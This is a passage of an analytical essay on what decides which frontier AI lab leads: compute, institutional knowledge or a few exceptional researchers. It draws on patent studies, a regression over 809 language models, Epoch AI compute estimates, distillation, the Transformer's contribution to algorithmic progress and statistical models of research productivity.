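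A list of a hundred names also doesn't show whether all hundred contributed equally or five of them made every important decision. Google's list is alphabetical and gives no roles, so Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appears among the H's with nothing to mark his position. Someone who fixed a single fault is listed the same way as someone who designed the model. Labs may add names out of courtesy, and they may leave out people whose earlier tools made the work possible.

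Contributor lists divided by type of work are more informative. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source family of models, credits 11 people for the data in the main training run, 17 for the data in the middle stage and 30 for the data in the final stage. Those 58 credits go to only 35 people, seven of whom worked on all three stages. Mikhail Yurochkin led at least two of the stages. The seven may know how a choice at one stage affects the next, which would make them harder to replace than most of the other 28. If so, even a large team can depend on a small group, though its members would be useful as much for connecting other people's work as for their own ideas.

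Successive author lists show how much a team changes. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and lists its authors alphabetically. Of the first 39 people whose full names it gives, 28 are also authors of V4. The same stretch of the alphabet in the V4 list contains about 45 newcomers. DeepSeek added many people quickly but kept most of those who had built the earlier model. Its continued success could therefore come from what the organisation had learned or from the people who stayed.

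### Inventors and their employers

Patent records can help separate inventors' contributions from their firms', because inventors sometimes change companies. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) uses 37 years of US patents and estimates that inventors' human capital, the skills they take with them, is 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining differences in inventors' output. The study covers over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?*.

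*Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation* (Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters, 2017), an earlier version of the study, explains the method with three imaginary inventors. Inventor A has two patents at company X, and inventor C has three at company Y. Inventor B has four at X and, after moving, six at Y. B's move suggests that working at Y rather than X adds two patents. Subtracting those two leaves C with one, against two for A, so C appears to be the weaker inventor despite having more patents.

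In the 2017 version, this method attributed 27% of the variation in inventors' output at real companies to lasting differences between inventors and 4.4% to lasting differences between firms. Output means patents weighted by citations, with credit for each patent divided among its inventors. The model left more than half of the variation unexplained. In computing and information technology, differences between inventors explained nearly 17 times as much of the variation as differences between firms.

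These shares describe differences among inventors and among firms, not how much each contributes to output. If every company's laboratory tripled its inventors' output, firms would explain none of the variation, yet an inventor who left to work alone would lose two-thirds of her output. This defence of the organisation helps less when the question is who leads, because if every frontier lab has equally good infrastructure, it may be essential to all of them and still not explain why one is ahead.

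The method also depends on people moving between firms for reasons unrelated to changes in their productivity. Suppose an inventor joins a company because it has promised her an unusually good project. Her output rises, and the method may attribute to her a gain that came from the project. The death of a co-inventor is a cleaner test because it isn't a career decision.

Patents are a poor measure of the work at a frontier lab. Cleaning data, keeping a training run alive and building a test that other people trust rarely lead to patents. Companies also differ in how readily they file, and a lab may choose not to file so that it can keep a method secret. The 2017 study estimated ability only for inventors who had a successful patent in at least four years, so it left out people who mainly help others invent. In its sample of listed companies, 32% of patents had a single inventor and only 23%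 had four or more. Work by one to three people is likely to depend more on the individual than a model with a hundred contributors does.

Employers seem to make some difference to individuals. *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?* is a study of over 760,000 US inventors.

Inventors who joined a large established company produced 6 to 11% less than those who joined a young firm, although their earnings rose by 12.6% more. The difference in output is modest, but it favours young firms.

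Companies may matter most because of the people they bring together. In the 2017 study, stronger inventors tended to move to firms whose other inventors were strong, as Kremer's model predicts. Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues describe the firm as a platform, or "binding glue", for talented workers. On that reading, a lab's advantage comes from having a large group of people who want to work with one another.

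### Turning a person's knowledge into the lab's

A researcher's knowledge becomes the lab's when her colleagues can use it without asking her. Suppose she discovers that a certain kind of corrupted file makes training fail. If she only remembers this, the lab needs her the next time such a file causes a failure. If she adds an automatic check to the shared code, the check will catch these files after she has left, even if nobody remembers why it is there.

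A program that saves each of 500 engineers two hours a week gives a lab the equivalent of 25 extra full-time staff. Its author deserves credit for all of that, but her replacement value may be close to zero, because the program keeps running after she resigns. Her replacement value is higher if the program needs constant repairs and only she understands it.

Records of experiments save work too. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict several tokens at once, and kept the method unchanged in V4 because V3 had shown that it worked. New staff could build on that result without repeating the tests. DeepSeek also wrote low-level code that gives identical numbers every time it repeats a calculation. Ordinary code can give slightly different numbers between runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a fault has gone away or just failed to reappear. With exact repetition, an engineer new to a fault can reproduce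 it and look for the cause.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on another family of models, attributes much of the developers' speed to infrastructure of this kind. The developers trained on several clouds and clusters and built their own software for running the models, and they call these choices crucial to releasing their largest model sooner. They had no equally talented team with worse tools to compare themselves with, so it is hard to know how much time the infrastructure saved.

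Some stored knowledge is public. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, cites a public program, with 24 named authors, for running benchmark tests. Such tools help a new lab catch up, but only private code and records can keep an established lab ahead. Writing methods down clearly also makes them easier to steal, and easier for staff to explain to a future employer.

Judgement is harder to store. A log can record that an experiment failed, but a researcher may suspect it failed because the model was too small, and would try it again next year. Wei's month of testing his own instinctive choices shows how much work it takes to turn hunches into results that other people can use. A lab that did this for every decision would have little compute left for new ideas. So a lab will probably leave much of its researchers' taste unrecorded, along with their knowledge of whom to ask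 and whose warnings to take seriously. This knowledge of colleagues is team-specific capital, which has value only while the same people work together, so a lab can lose it through resignations without any rival gaining it.

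## The view that compute decides

People who think compute decides who leads in AI expect a lab with gifted researchers and well-run teams to usually lose to a rival that trains bigger models. They argue that most methods are public or easy to copy, that every big lab has capable staff, and that models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows. The lab that can pay for the most chips should therefore lead, and its chips will also attract researchers who want to run large experiments.

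In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this view on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They use "secret sauce" to mean anything that lets one company get better models than another from the same compute.

### What 809 models show

For each model, they collected its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Most of the models were open ones from a public leaderboard, and only 122 came from major developers. The researchers then estimated this equation:

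ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

On the left, y is a model's score as a fraction, after a correction for lucky guesses. The logarithm turns the score into log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50%, 1.1 for 75% and 2.2 for 90%. Scores flatten near the top of the scale, but log-odds keep rising roughly in line with the logarithm of compute.

On the right, c is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The term δ depends only on when a model came out, so it captures methods that spread to everyone. The developer effect, ν, measures how much better a company's models score than a small developer's, after allowing for compute and release date. The term ε is what remains unexplained for a particular model, and β₀ is a constant.

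Their estimate of β_c is 0.79, and this makes it possible to express the other terms as amounts of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

DeepSeek's models scored as well as a small developer's would have with 2.3 times the compute, which corresponds to a developer effect of 0.28. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 corresponds to 60.5 times the compute. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute.

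Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among major developers. Company effects explain 14 to 18% in these two samples, though the share reaches 34% in an analysis that splits the major developers' models by size. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models, and the equation does not explain it.

Models from the same company differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile, even with each company's average removed. That gap is larger than the one between DeepSeek's average and Microsoft's. A company usually builds its models with many of the same people and tools, so employing good researchers evidently doesn't make every model efficient. Some of the spread may be deliberate,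 because companies build specialised models that aren't meant to do well on a general test, and some is probably error in the data.

At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance. This figure comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The growth in compute accounts for a rise of 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's developer effect and Meta's added 0.3. The total of 3.9 exceeds the actual rise mostly because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute than its rivals.

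### Rivals have similar amounts of compute

The comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 explains why a model from 2025 beats one from 2023. But models that compete for the lead come out within months of each other, and no frontier lab has 5,000 times as much compute as another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five American labs was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column of the table shows how much more efficient than OpenAI each lab would have to be to make up the difference in compute.

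| Lab | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Efficiency needed to match OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 2.8 |

These are middle estimates, and the range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. Even so, the largest gap in the table is less than threefold. According to the equation, 2.8 times as much compute raises a score from 50% to 59%. A 41-fold difference in efficiency, like the one between good and bad models from a single company, raises it from 50% to 78%. A lab needs an enormous amount of compute to be on this list, but differences in efficiency are large enough to change the order.

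The gaps also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their stocks of chips grew at those rates, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic would shrink from about 1.5-fold to 1.1-fold in a year. Someone who believes that compute decides would expect two labs with almost equal amounts of it to be nearly tied, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026. But a believer in star researchers could explain the tie just as easily by saying that both labs have some.

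### What would offset a rival's compute

Suppose a lab's model scores 50% and a new team doubles the efficiency of the lab's methods. The logarithm of 2 is 0.30, and multiplying this by 0.79 gives a gain of 0.24 in log-odds, which raises the score to about 56%. A rival that uses the original methods with four times the compute gains 0.48 and scores 62%. To match the rival, the team has to make its methods four times as efficient as the rival's, because efficiency multiplies compute in this equation.

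A small group would struggle to offset a fourfold disadvantage in compute. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the group's methods have to stay about seven months ahead of its rival's. Rivals needed only about four months to produce their own reasoning models after OpenAI's, so most ideas would reach the richer lab too soon for that lead to last. Offsetting a 1.5-fold disadvantage takes a lead of only two months, which a few good researchers could plausibly provide.

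A lab's share of compute is a good measure of its power when labs' shares differ many times over, but not when they are within a factor of two or three. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, a gap that would be hard to close with better ideas.

National shares can mislead in another way, because compute helps a lab only if the lab can use it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that frontier labs probably use less than half of all AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's chips at around 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total. China's tenth would then be about 2 million, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If China had put all of it into one lab, that lab would have had more compute than any in the table.

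Labs also need compute to serve their users, so a popular product takes chips away from researchers, though it also brings in money to buy more. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users, which left roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and development. If Anthropic had kept 70% of its compute for research, it would have had 833,000, nearly as many as OpenAI, even though OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute in total.

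### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues say a developer effect may include good data, engineering and "teacher" models, among other things, so the effects can't be read simply as a ranking of companies by the quality of their researchers. A teacher is a strong model whose answers a developer uses to train a weaker one, a practice known as distillation.

Much of Microsoft's factor of 60.5 could come from compute that others used to train "teacher" models, whose output then helped train Microsoft's models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how synthetic data, meaning text that other models write, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. It also describes DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. The equation counts only the compute that went into the final model,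 so a student like DistilBERT looks about thirty times as efficient as its teacher, even though someone had to train the teacher first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its estimates for this reason.

Ordinary data work matters too. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models on many combinations of model designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the data improvement came from filtering web pages more carefully. A lab can look for better filters by trying many and measuring the results, which seems to depend less on rare insight than inventing a new kind of model does. The researchers warn that clean data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn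 from a lot of mediocre text as well.

The developer effects for the companies at the centre of the debate are too uncertain to use. The estimates are factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 13 for xAI and 2.3 for DeepSeek, but none differs from a small developer's by a statistically significant amount. Judging by its standard error, OpenAI's true factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550.

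One reason for the uncertainty is that companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training compute. Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for 16 models. If the estimate for an OpenAI model is twice the true value, OpenAI will look half as efficient as it is. When they left these models out, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model in the data. Compute was still the largest source of improvement at the frontier, contributing 1.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress.

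### People's work that counts as compute

Some of what the equation attributes to compute is the work of researchers and engineers. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from other chips. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collected published figures for how much of their chips' capacity different developers used. Meta used 38 to 43% with 16,000 chips for Llama 3.1, and MegaScale, another large system from the same year, used 55% with 12,000. Given the same chips and time, MegaScale's developers could do about 1.4 times as much training. In the equation, their model would have a higher c and no better developer effect, although the difference came entirely from engineering.

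The people who ran the experiment on data make a similar point about model design. They think it has helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable, because training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. A researcher who solves one of these problems may not make small models any more efficient, but she may allow her lab to train a model ten times larger.

People also decided to scale up and raised the money for it. If a few executives and researchers persuaded investors to pay for 5,000 times as much compute, then those individuals greatly influenced the frontier, even if every later improvement came from chips. How hard they were to replace depends on how soon someone else would have done the same. Several companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, so the decision to scale no longer sets any of them apart.

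Who leads may still depend on how a developer decides to use its compute. According to Josh You of Epoch AI, GPT-4.5, the best model in the study, disappointed OpenAI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that he believes the company thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI then shifted its effort to post-training, the stage after the main training run in which reasoning models learn to work through problems. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, with less training compute.

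Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers cut the compute for the main training run about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of main training plus $2 million of post-training achieves what had taken $200 million plus $2 million. A tenfold saving is more than three times the largest gap in compute between the five American labs. But the new methods were expensive to develop. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and most spending of this kind goes to experiments. OpenAI probably used more compute to work out how to train the model, even though the training itself took less.

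The 809 models show almost none of this, because Mertens and colleagues ended their sample in March 2025 and excluded reasoning models. Progress at the frontier depended less on compute when they added ten reasoning models as a check, although compute was still the biggest factor. When they repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, the gain from shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread among models from the same company was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Methods therefore seem to matter more for some abilities than for others.

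Extra compute may also improve the largest models less than the headline estimate implies. For the larger half of major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. A fourfold advantage then raises a score from 50% to 57%, not 62%. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which predicts that returns to raw compute will shrink until modest models come close to the best ones. That would weaken the case that compute decides who leads, but it wouldn't strengthen the case for most researchers either. Doubling a model's efficiency has the same effect as doubling its compute, so if extra compute stops producing a lead, ordinary efficiency gains will too. Only an idea that changed how much models gain from compute would still make a large difference.

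### The Transformer as a test case

The Transformer was an idea of that kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Thompson worked on both this study and the one on 809 models, so the two are not fully independent.

The researchers trained small models and changed one component at a time, such as the method for adjusting the model's weights or for keeping track of word order. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. If each inventor took credit for the gain measured for their own change,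 their combined claims would be almost three times the real total.

The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It reaches about 77-fold over the LSTM at the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to 352-fold at 2023 levels. They credit another 3.7-fold to Chinchilla scaling, a correction made in 2022 when researchers found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of training data, and 2.6-fold to all the other changes they included. Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and adding Chinchilla scaling brings the share to 88%.

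The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated to around 100,000 times the compute they used to train their largest LSTMs. They didn't run experiments on data, and they left out inventions since 2023, including reasoning. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the study tested only a handful of the many changes in recent models. But the post itself reaches a similar conclusion about core algorithms, with a guess that improvements to them since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than tenfold.

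If that is roughly right, eight researchers at Google produced more of the measured gain than everyone else in the field combined. This is the best evidence in AI that a few people can have an enormous effect on progress. Yet they didn't decide which lab leads, because they published the design and every lab could use it without hiring any of them. OpenAI used it to build GPT-4, which led the field for about a year starting in 2023.

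The outcome might have been different if Google had kept the design secret. A 77-fold advantage is far bigger than any gap in compute between today's frontier labs, so Google could have led until someone else found or copied the idea. Nobody knows how long that would have taken, and the replacement value of the eight researchers depends on it. If another group would have published something similar in 2019, the eight moved the field forward by two years, and the 352-fold figure greatly overstates how much depended on them.

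The labs with the most compute also gained the most from the Transformer. Suppose the design makes a lab with little compute eight times as efficient and a richer lab 77 times as efficient. If the richer lab had 1,000 times as much compute as the smaller one before, it now has almost 10,000 times as much effective compute. So an idea that everyone can use for free can increase a rich lab's lead.

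Compute affects who can find such ideas. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Chinchilla scaling is an example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake Chinchilla scaling corrected went unnoticed for two years because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs. An equally talented researcher at a small lab could have suspected the mistake but would have had trouble proving it.

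### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Labs with little compute are a natural test of how much talent can achieve. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs like these two can catch up by inventing better methods, copying richer labs' methods, or training on the outputs of richer labs' models.

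A lab that can't afford large training runs has more reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, and DeepSeek has come up with several influential ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some of the best ideas help large runs most. Epoch AI adds that richer labs probably have the best researchers because they can pay more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

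Epoch AI notes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (the formulas that relate performance to compute) and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which it takes as evidence that rich labs also innovate more. These companies had both more compute and the money to hire whomever they wanted, so their record can't show whether compute or talent mattered. If money buys both, a lab's share of compute partly measures its share of talent.

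Labs can copy each other's methods quickly, but seldom completely. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took about seven months to build a rival from limited public information. It scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. By a speculative estimate, DeepSeek's R1 used only a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and a richer competitor would keep improving in the meantime. Rich labs can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their models and methods.

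Epoch AI thinks distillation does the most to help labs with less compute keep up. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens of training text. DeepSeek had used only about 4 billion tokens to pass many of R1's abilities to smaller models. But the smallest models lost a lot. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Rich labs can also limit distillation by refusing to sell access to their best models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold gap in compute, but not a tenfold one.

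The lag between open and closed models is consistent with this guess. Many of the best open models come from Chinese labs with relatively little compute. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards report in the June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that open models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If methods improve tenfold a year and training compute grows about fourfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume for notable models, effective compute grows fortyfold a year. A lab with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should then be about seven months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to only a 3.4-fold gap in effective compute, so these labs seem to have made up for a factor of about three.

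This calculation is rough, because both growth rates are uncertain and some open models come from companies with far more than a tenth of a frontier lab's compute. If it is about right, labs with little compute have made up a large part of their disadvantage. But much of that gain probably came from distillation and copying, which can bring a lab close to the leader but not ahead of it.

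## How unequal researchers' output is, and how much of it is ability

A lab needs new ideas to get ahead of its rivals. Whether a few people could supply most of them depends on how unequal researchers' output is. Statisticians have been measuring that inequality in science for a century.

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how many papers chemists and physicists had written. He found that the number of authors falls with the square of the number of papers:

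authors with n papers = authors with one paper ÷ n²

Under Lotka's law, for every 100 people with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the law implies that 7.5% of authors write half of all papers.

Later counts usually find a larger group. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) cites two studies from the 1970s in which about 15% of scientists wrote half of all papers. Among the 2,453 computer science professors in its own data, 20% wrote half. Lotka's data included many people who published only once, and few people like that become professors.

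The professors' output has also become more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone publishes the same amount and close to 1 when one person writes nearly everything, fell from 0.62 in the 1970s to 0.40 in the 2000s. Way and colleagues suggest that departments may have become stricter about whom they keep, or that the least productive professors now publish more.

Kwiek and Roszka (2024) studied the output of 152,043 Polish scientists over 30 years, accounting for journal prestige. The top 1% produced about 10% of the output and the top 10% almost half, and these shares hardly changed as Polish science grew. If a frontier lab of 1,000 researchers were similar, its best ten would do a tenth of the work. Losing all ten for a year, with nobody taking over their work, would set the lab back 1.4 points on the ECI, or about five weeks of progress.

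### Eight steps to a paper

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. Few human abilities vary that much from person to person. Shockley suggested that research needs several abilities whose effects multiply.

According to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he listed eight steps. A scientist has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with any changes the journal wants. If p is the chance of getting through each step, then:

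rate of publishing ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight steps publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). An advantage of 63% at each step is enough for a fiftyfold difference.

Such all-round advantages are rare. If the eight skills were unrelated, only one person in 256 would be above average at all of them. But if the same qualities help with several steps, more people will be good at all eight or bad at all eight, and output will be more unequal.

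Shockley's second explanation, as described in *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), is that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can consider at once. Someone who can consider five ideas can form 26 combinations of two or more, while someone who can consider eight can form 247. Shockley presented both explanations as speculation.

The eight steps probably matter less in a frontier lab than in a university, because colleagues can share them. Someone who finds good problems but writes badly can work with someone who writes well, and a lab doesn't need a journal to accept its methods before using them. If only three skills still depended on one person, a researcher who was 50% better at each would be 3.4 times as productive, rather than 26 times as with all eight.

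### Lognormal or power law

When output is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is a sum, which tends towards a bell curve. Output itself is therefore roughly lognormal, and its spread is measured by σ, the standard deviation of its logarithm. If the factors are a person's skill at eight independent steps, and being one standard deviation above average makes a person 42% better at a step, σ is about 1.

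Lotka's law is a power law. In a power law, the number of people falls by the same factor every time output doubles, and in Lotka's case that factor is four. Lognormals with a large spread and power laws are both heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total, but how much can differ greatly:

| Group | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Lognormal, σ = 1.68 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
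| Top 20% | 56% of output | 80% | 80% |
| Top 10% | 39% | 66% | 73% |
| Top 1% | 9% | 26% | 53% |
| Top 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 38% |

The last two columns both fit Coelho's suggestion that 20% of AI researchers make 80% of the contributions, but the top 1% produce a quarter of the output in one and half in the other. So even if Coelho's figure is right, we can't tell from it whether a lab of 1,000 people depends on ten of them or on a hundred.

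The shape of the distribution matters even more if a lab has already hired well. Suppose it employs only people from the top 1% of the field. If output follows a power law, the upper part of the distribution has the same shape as the whole, so the best 1% of the lab's staff would still produce 53% of its output. If output is lognormal with σ = 1, they would produce only 3.5%, and the lab might not depend on any small group.

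The Polish figures look more like a lognormal than a power law. The top 10% of scientists produced almost half the output, and the top 1% produced 10%, which is about a fifth of what the top 10% produced. Under a power law, the top 1% would have produced half of the top 10%'s output, and under a lognormal with σ = 1, about a quarter. However, Kwiek and Roszka describe scientists' output as a power law and cite an earlier survey in which the top 10% were as unequal among themselves as everyone else. Their newer figures are averages over 15 disciplines, some of which may be closer to a power law.

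The two distributions are often impossible to tell apart in a sample because they differ most among the very best researchers, and a sample contains few of them. A sample of 200 researchers includes about two from the top 1%, so one person's exceptional decade can change the result. Zener (1970) found that Shockley's samples were too small to distinguish between a power law, a lognormal and Zener's own theory, in which success depends on curiosity, intellectual tools and drive.

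Larger samples don't always settle whether data follow a power law. Daniel and Todd describe a reanalysis of 24 data sets that earlier researchers had taken to be power laws. It ruled out a power law in seven, and in 16 of the other 17 another distribution fitted about as well. Even when a power law is right, a small error in its slope can greatly change the estimated share of the people at the top. Two standard programs analysed the same data on bestselling novelists and estimated slopes of 2.08 and 2.20. The first slope implies that the top 1% of these novelists take up 71% of all the weeks on the bestseller list, and the second implies 46%.

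### What counts as output

Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis made the best-known case that power laws describe human performance in general. In 2012 they published an analysis of 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They measured researchers' output by counting papers in leading journals. A power law usually fitted the samples better than a bell curve did, and they concluded that a small elite produces much of the output in many occupations.

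James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that the choice of measure and sample creates much of the skew. A count of papers in leading journals, for example, leaves out everyone who has none. In Beck and his colleagues' data, basketball players' points per minute on court were not heavy-tailed. Total points are likely to be more unequal, because coaches give the best scorers more time. Similarly, if an AI lab gives its best researchers the most compute, their total results can be far ahead of their colleagues' even if their results per experiment are only slightly better.

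Neither side's statistics settle the argument. A power law can fit better than a bell curve and still fit worse than a lognormal. Daniel and Todd point out that Beck and his colleagues had trouble fitting power laws with their software, and partly for that reason compared the bell curve only with an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed.

Within science, too, the degree of inequality depends on the measure. By Daniel and Todd's calculations, the top 1% of physicists with long careers wrote 4.0% of the papers and received about 7% of the citations. Among scientists with above-average citations for papers in the journal *Nature*, the top 1% received 26% of the citations, with each paper's citations divided among its authors. In moderately complex jobs such as cooking, the top 1% produced 3.7% of the output, only slightly less than the top physicists' 4.0% share of papers, although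 both figures come from fitted curves.

The choice of measure affects how unequal researchers' output appears. Kwiek (2026), in *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity (JPNP)*, weights each paper by its journal's percentile rank in the field, raised to the power 2.5. A paper in a journal at the 90th percentile then counts 4.3 times as much as one at the 50th, compared with 1.8 times if the weight is proportional to rank. The steeper weighting shows real differences that a simple count hides if prestigious journals publish much better work, but otherwise it creates differences that aren't there.

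### Ability and luck in physics

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate scientists' ability from luck. From 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals, they selected 2,887 who had published regularly and had careers of at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in its first ten years.

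Researchers have found that a physicist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first they publish, the last, or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

The timing of a success therefore looks like chance. If success were entirely chance, however, physicists who wrote equally many papers would have similar records, apart from luck. In fact, some got far more citations per paper throughout their careers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed this model:

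citations to a paper = Q × p

Q is a personal factor that stays the same for a whole career. The luck factor, p, is different for every paper, and everyone draws it from the same distribution.

On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p (luck) is 0.93 and the variance of Q is 0.21, so luck accounts for 82% of the variation between single papers and Q for 18%. Over many papers, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. For physicists with 30 papers each, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93 ÷ 30, or 0.03, and Q accounts for 87% of the variation in their average log impact. A long record is therefore good evidence of a person's Q, but a lab that recruits someone because of one famous paper may be selecting mostly for luck.

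The physicists' Q varied much less than their papers' luck. A physicist at the 99th percentile has a Q 2.9 times the median, while a paper at the 99th percentile for luck has a p 9.4 times the median. If the model held for extreme values, about one scientist in four million would have a Q ten times the median. A sample of 2,887 people is too small to check that, but the study doesn't support the idea of "10-100x" researchers, at least in impact per paper. Total career impact is more unequal because some scientists also write many more papers. At the 99th percentile, it is 7.5 times the median.

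Q was also fairly stable. The researchers compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the change in Q was no larger than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking by number of papers worked worst. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) tested the same model on people in creative fields and found that it fitted much better than a model based on luck alone.

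### Why a stable record need not mean ability

Critics have questioned whether Q is stable and what it means. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the model describes differences between people well but misses changes within a career. Scientists have periods when their work has more impact than usual, so their two most cited papers tend to come close together. If AI researchers have such periods too, a lab that hires someone at the height of their fame may do so just as the period is ending.

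Citations may also be a poor guide to a paper's quality. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites evidence that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, an estimate based on how misprints spread. An early model of random copying couldn't explain why some scientists repeatedly have high impact, but the paper proposes an improved version that could. If the new model is right, a high Q could partly reflect other scientists' citing habits.

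The journal a paper appears in also affects how often it is cited. Kwiek and Roszka describe a study of 4,532 papers that were each published in two journals. The copy in the higher-impact journal got twice as many citations as the identical one in the other journal. If a scientist's reputation gave all her papers a similar boost, her Q would be twice that of an equally good but unknown colleague.

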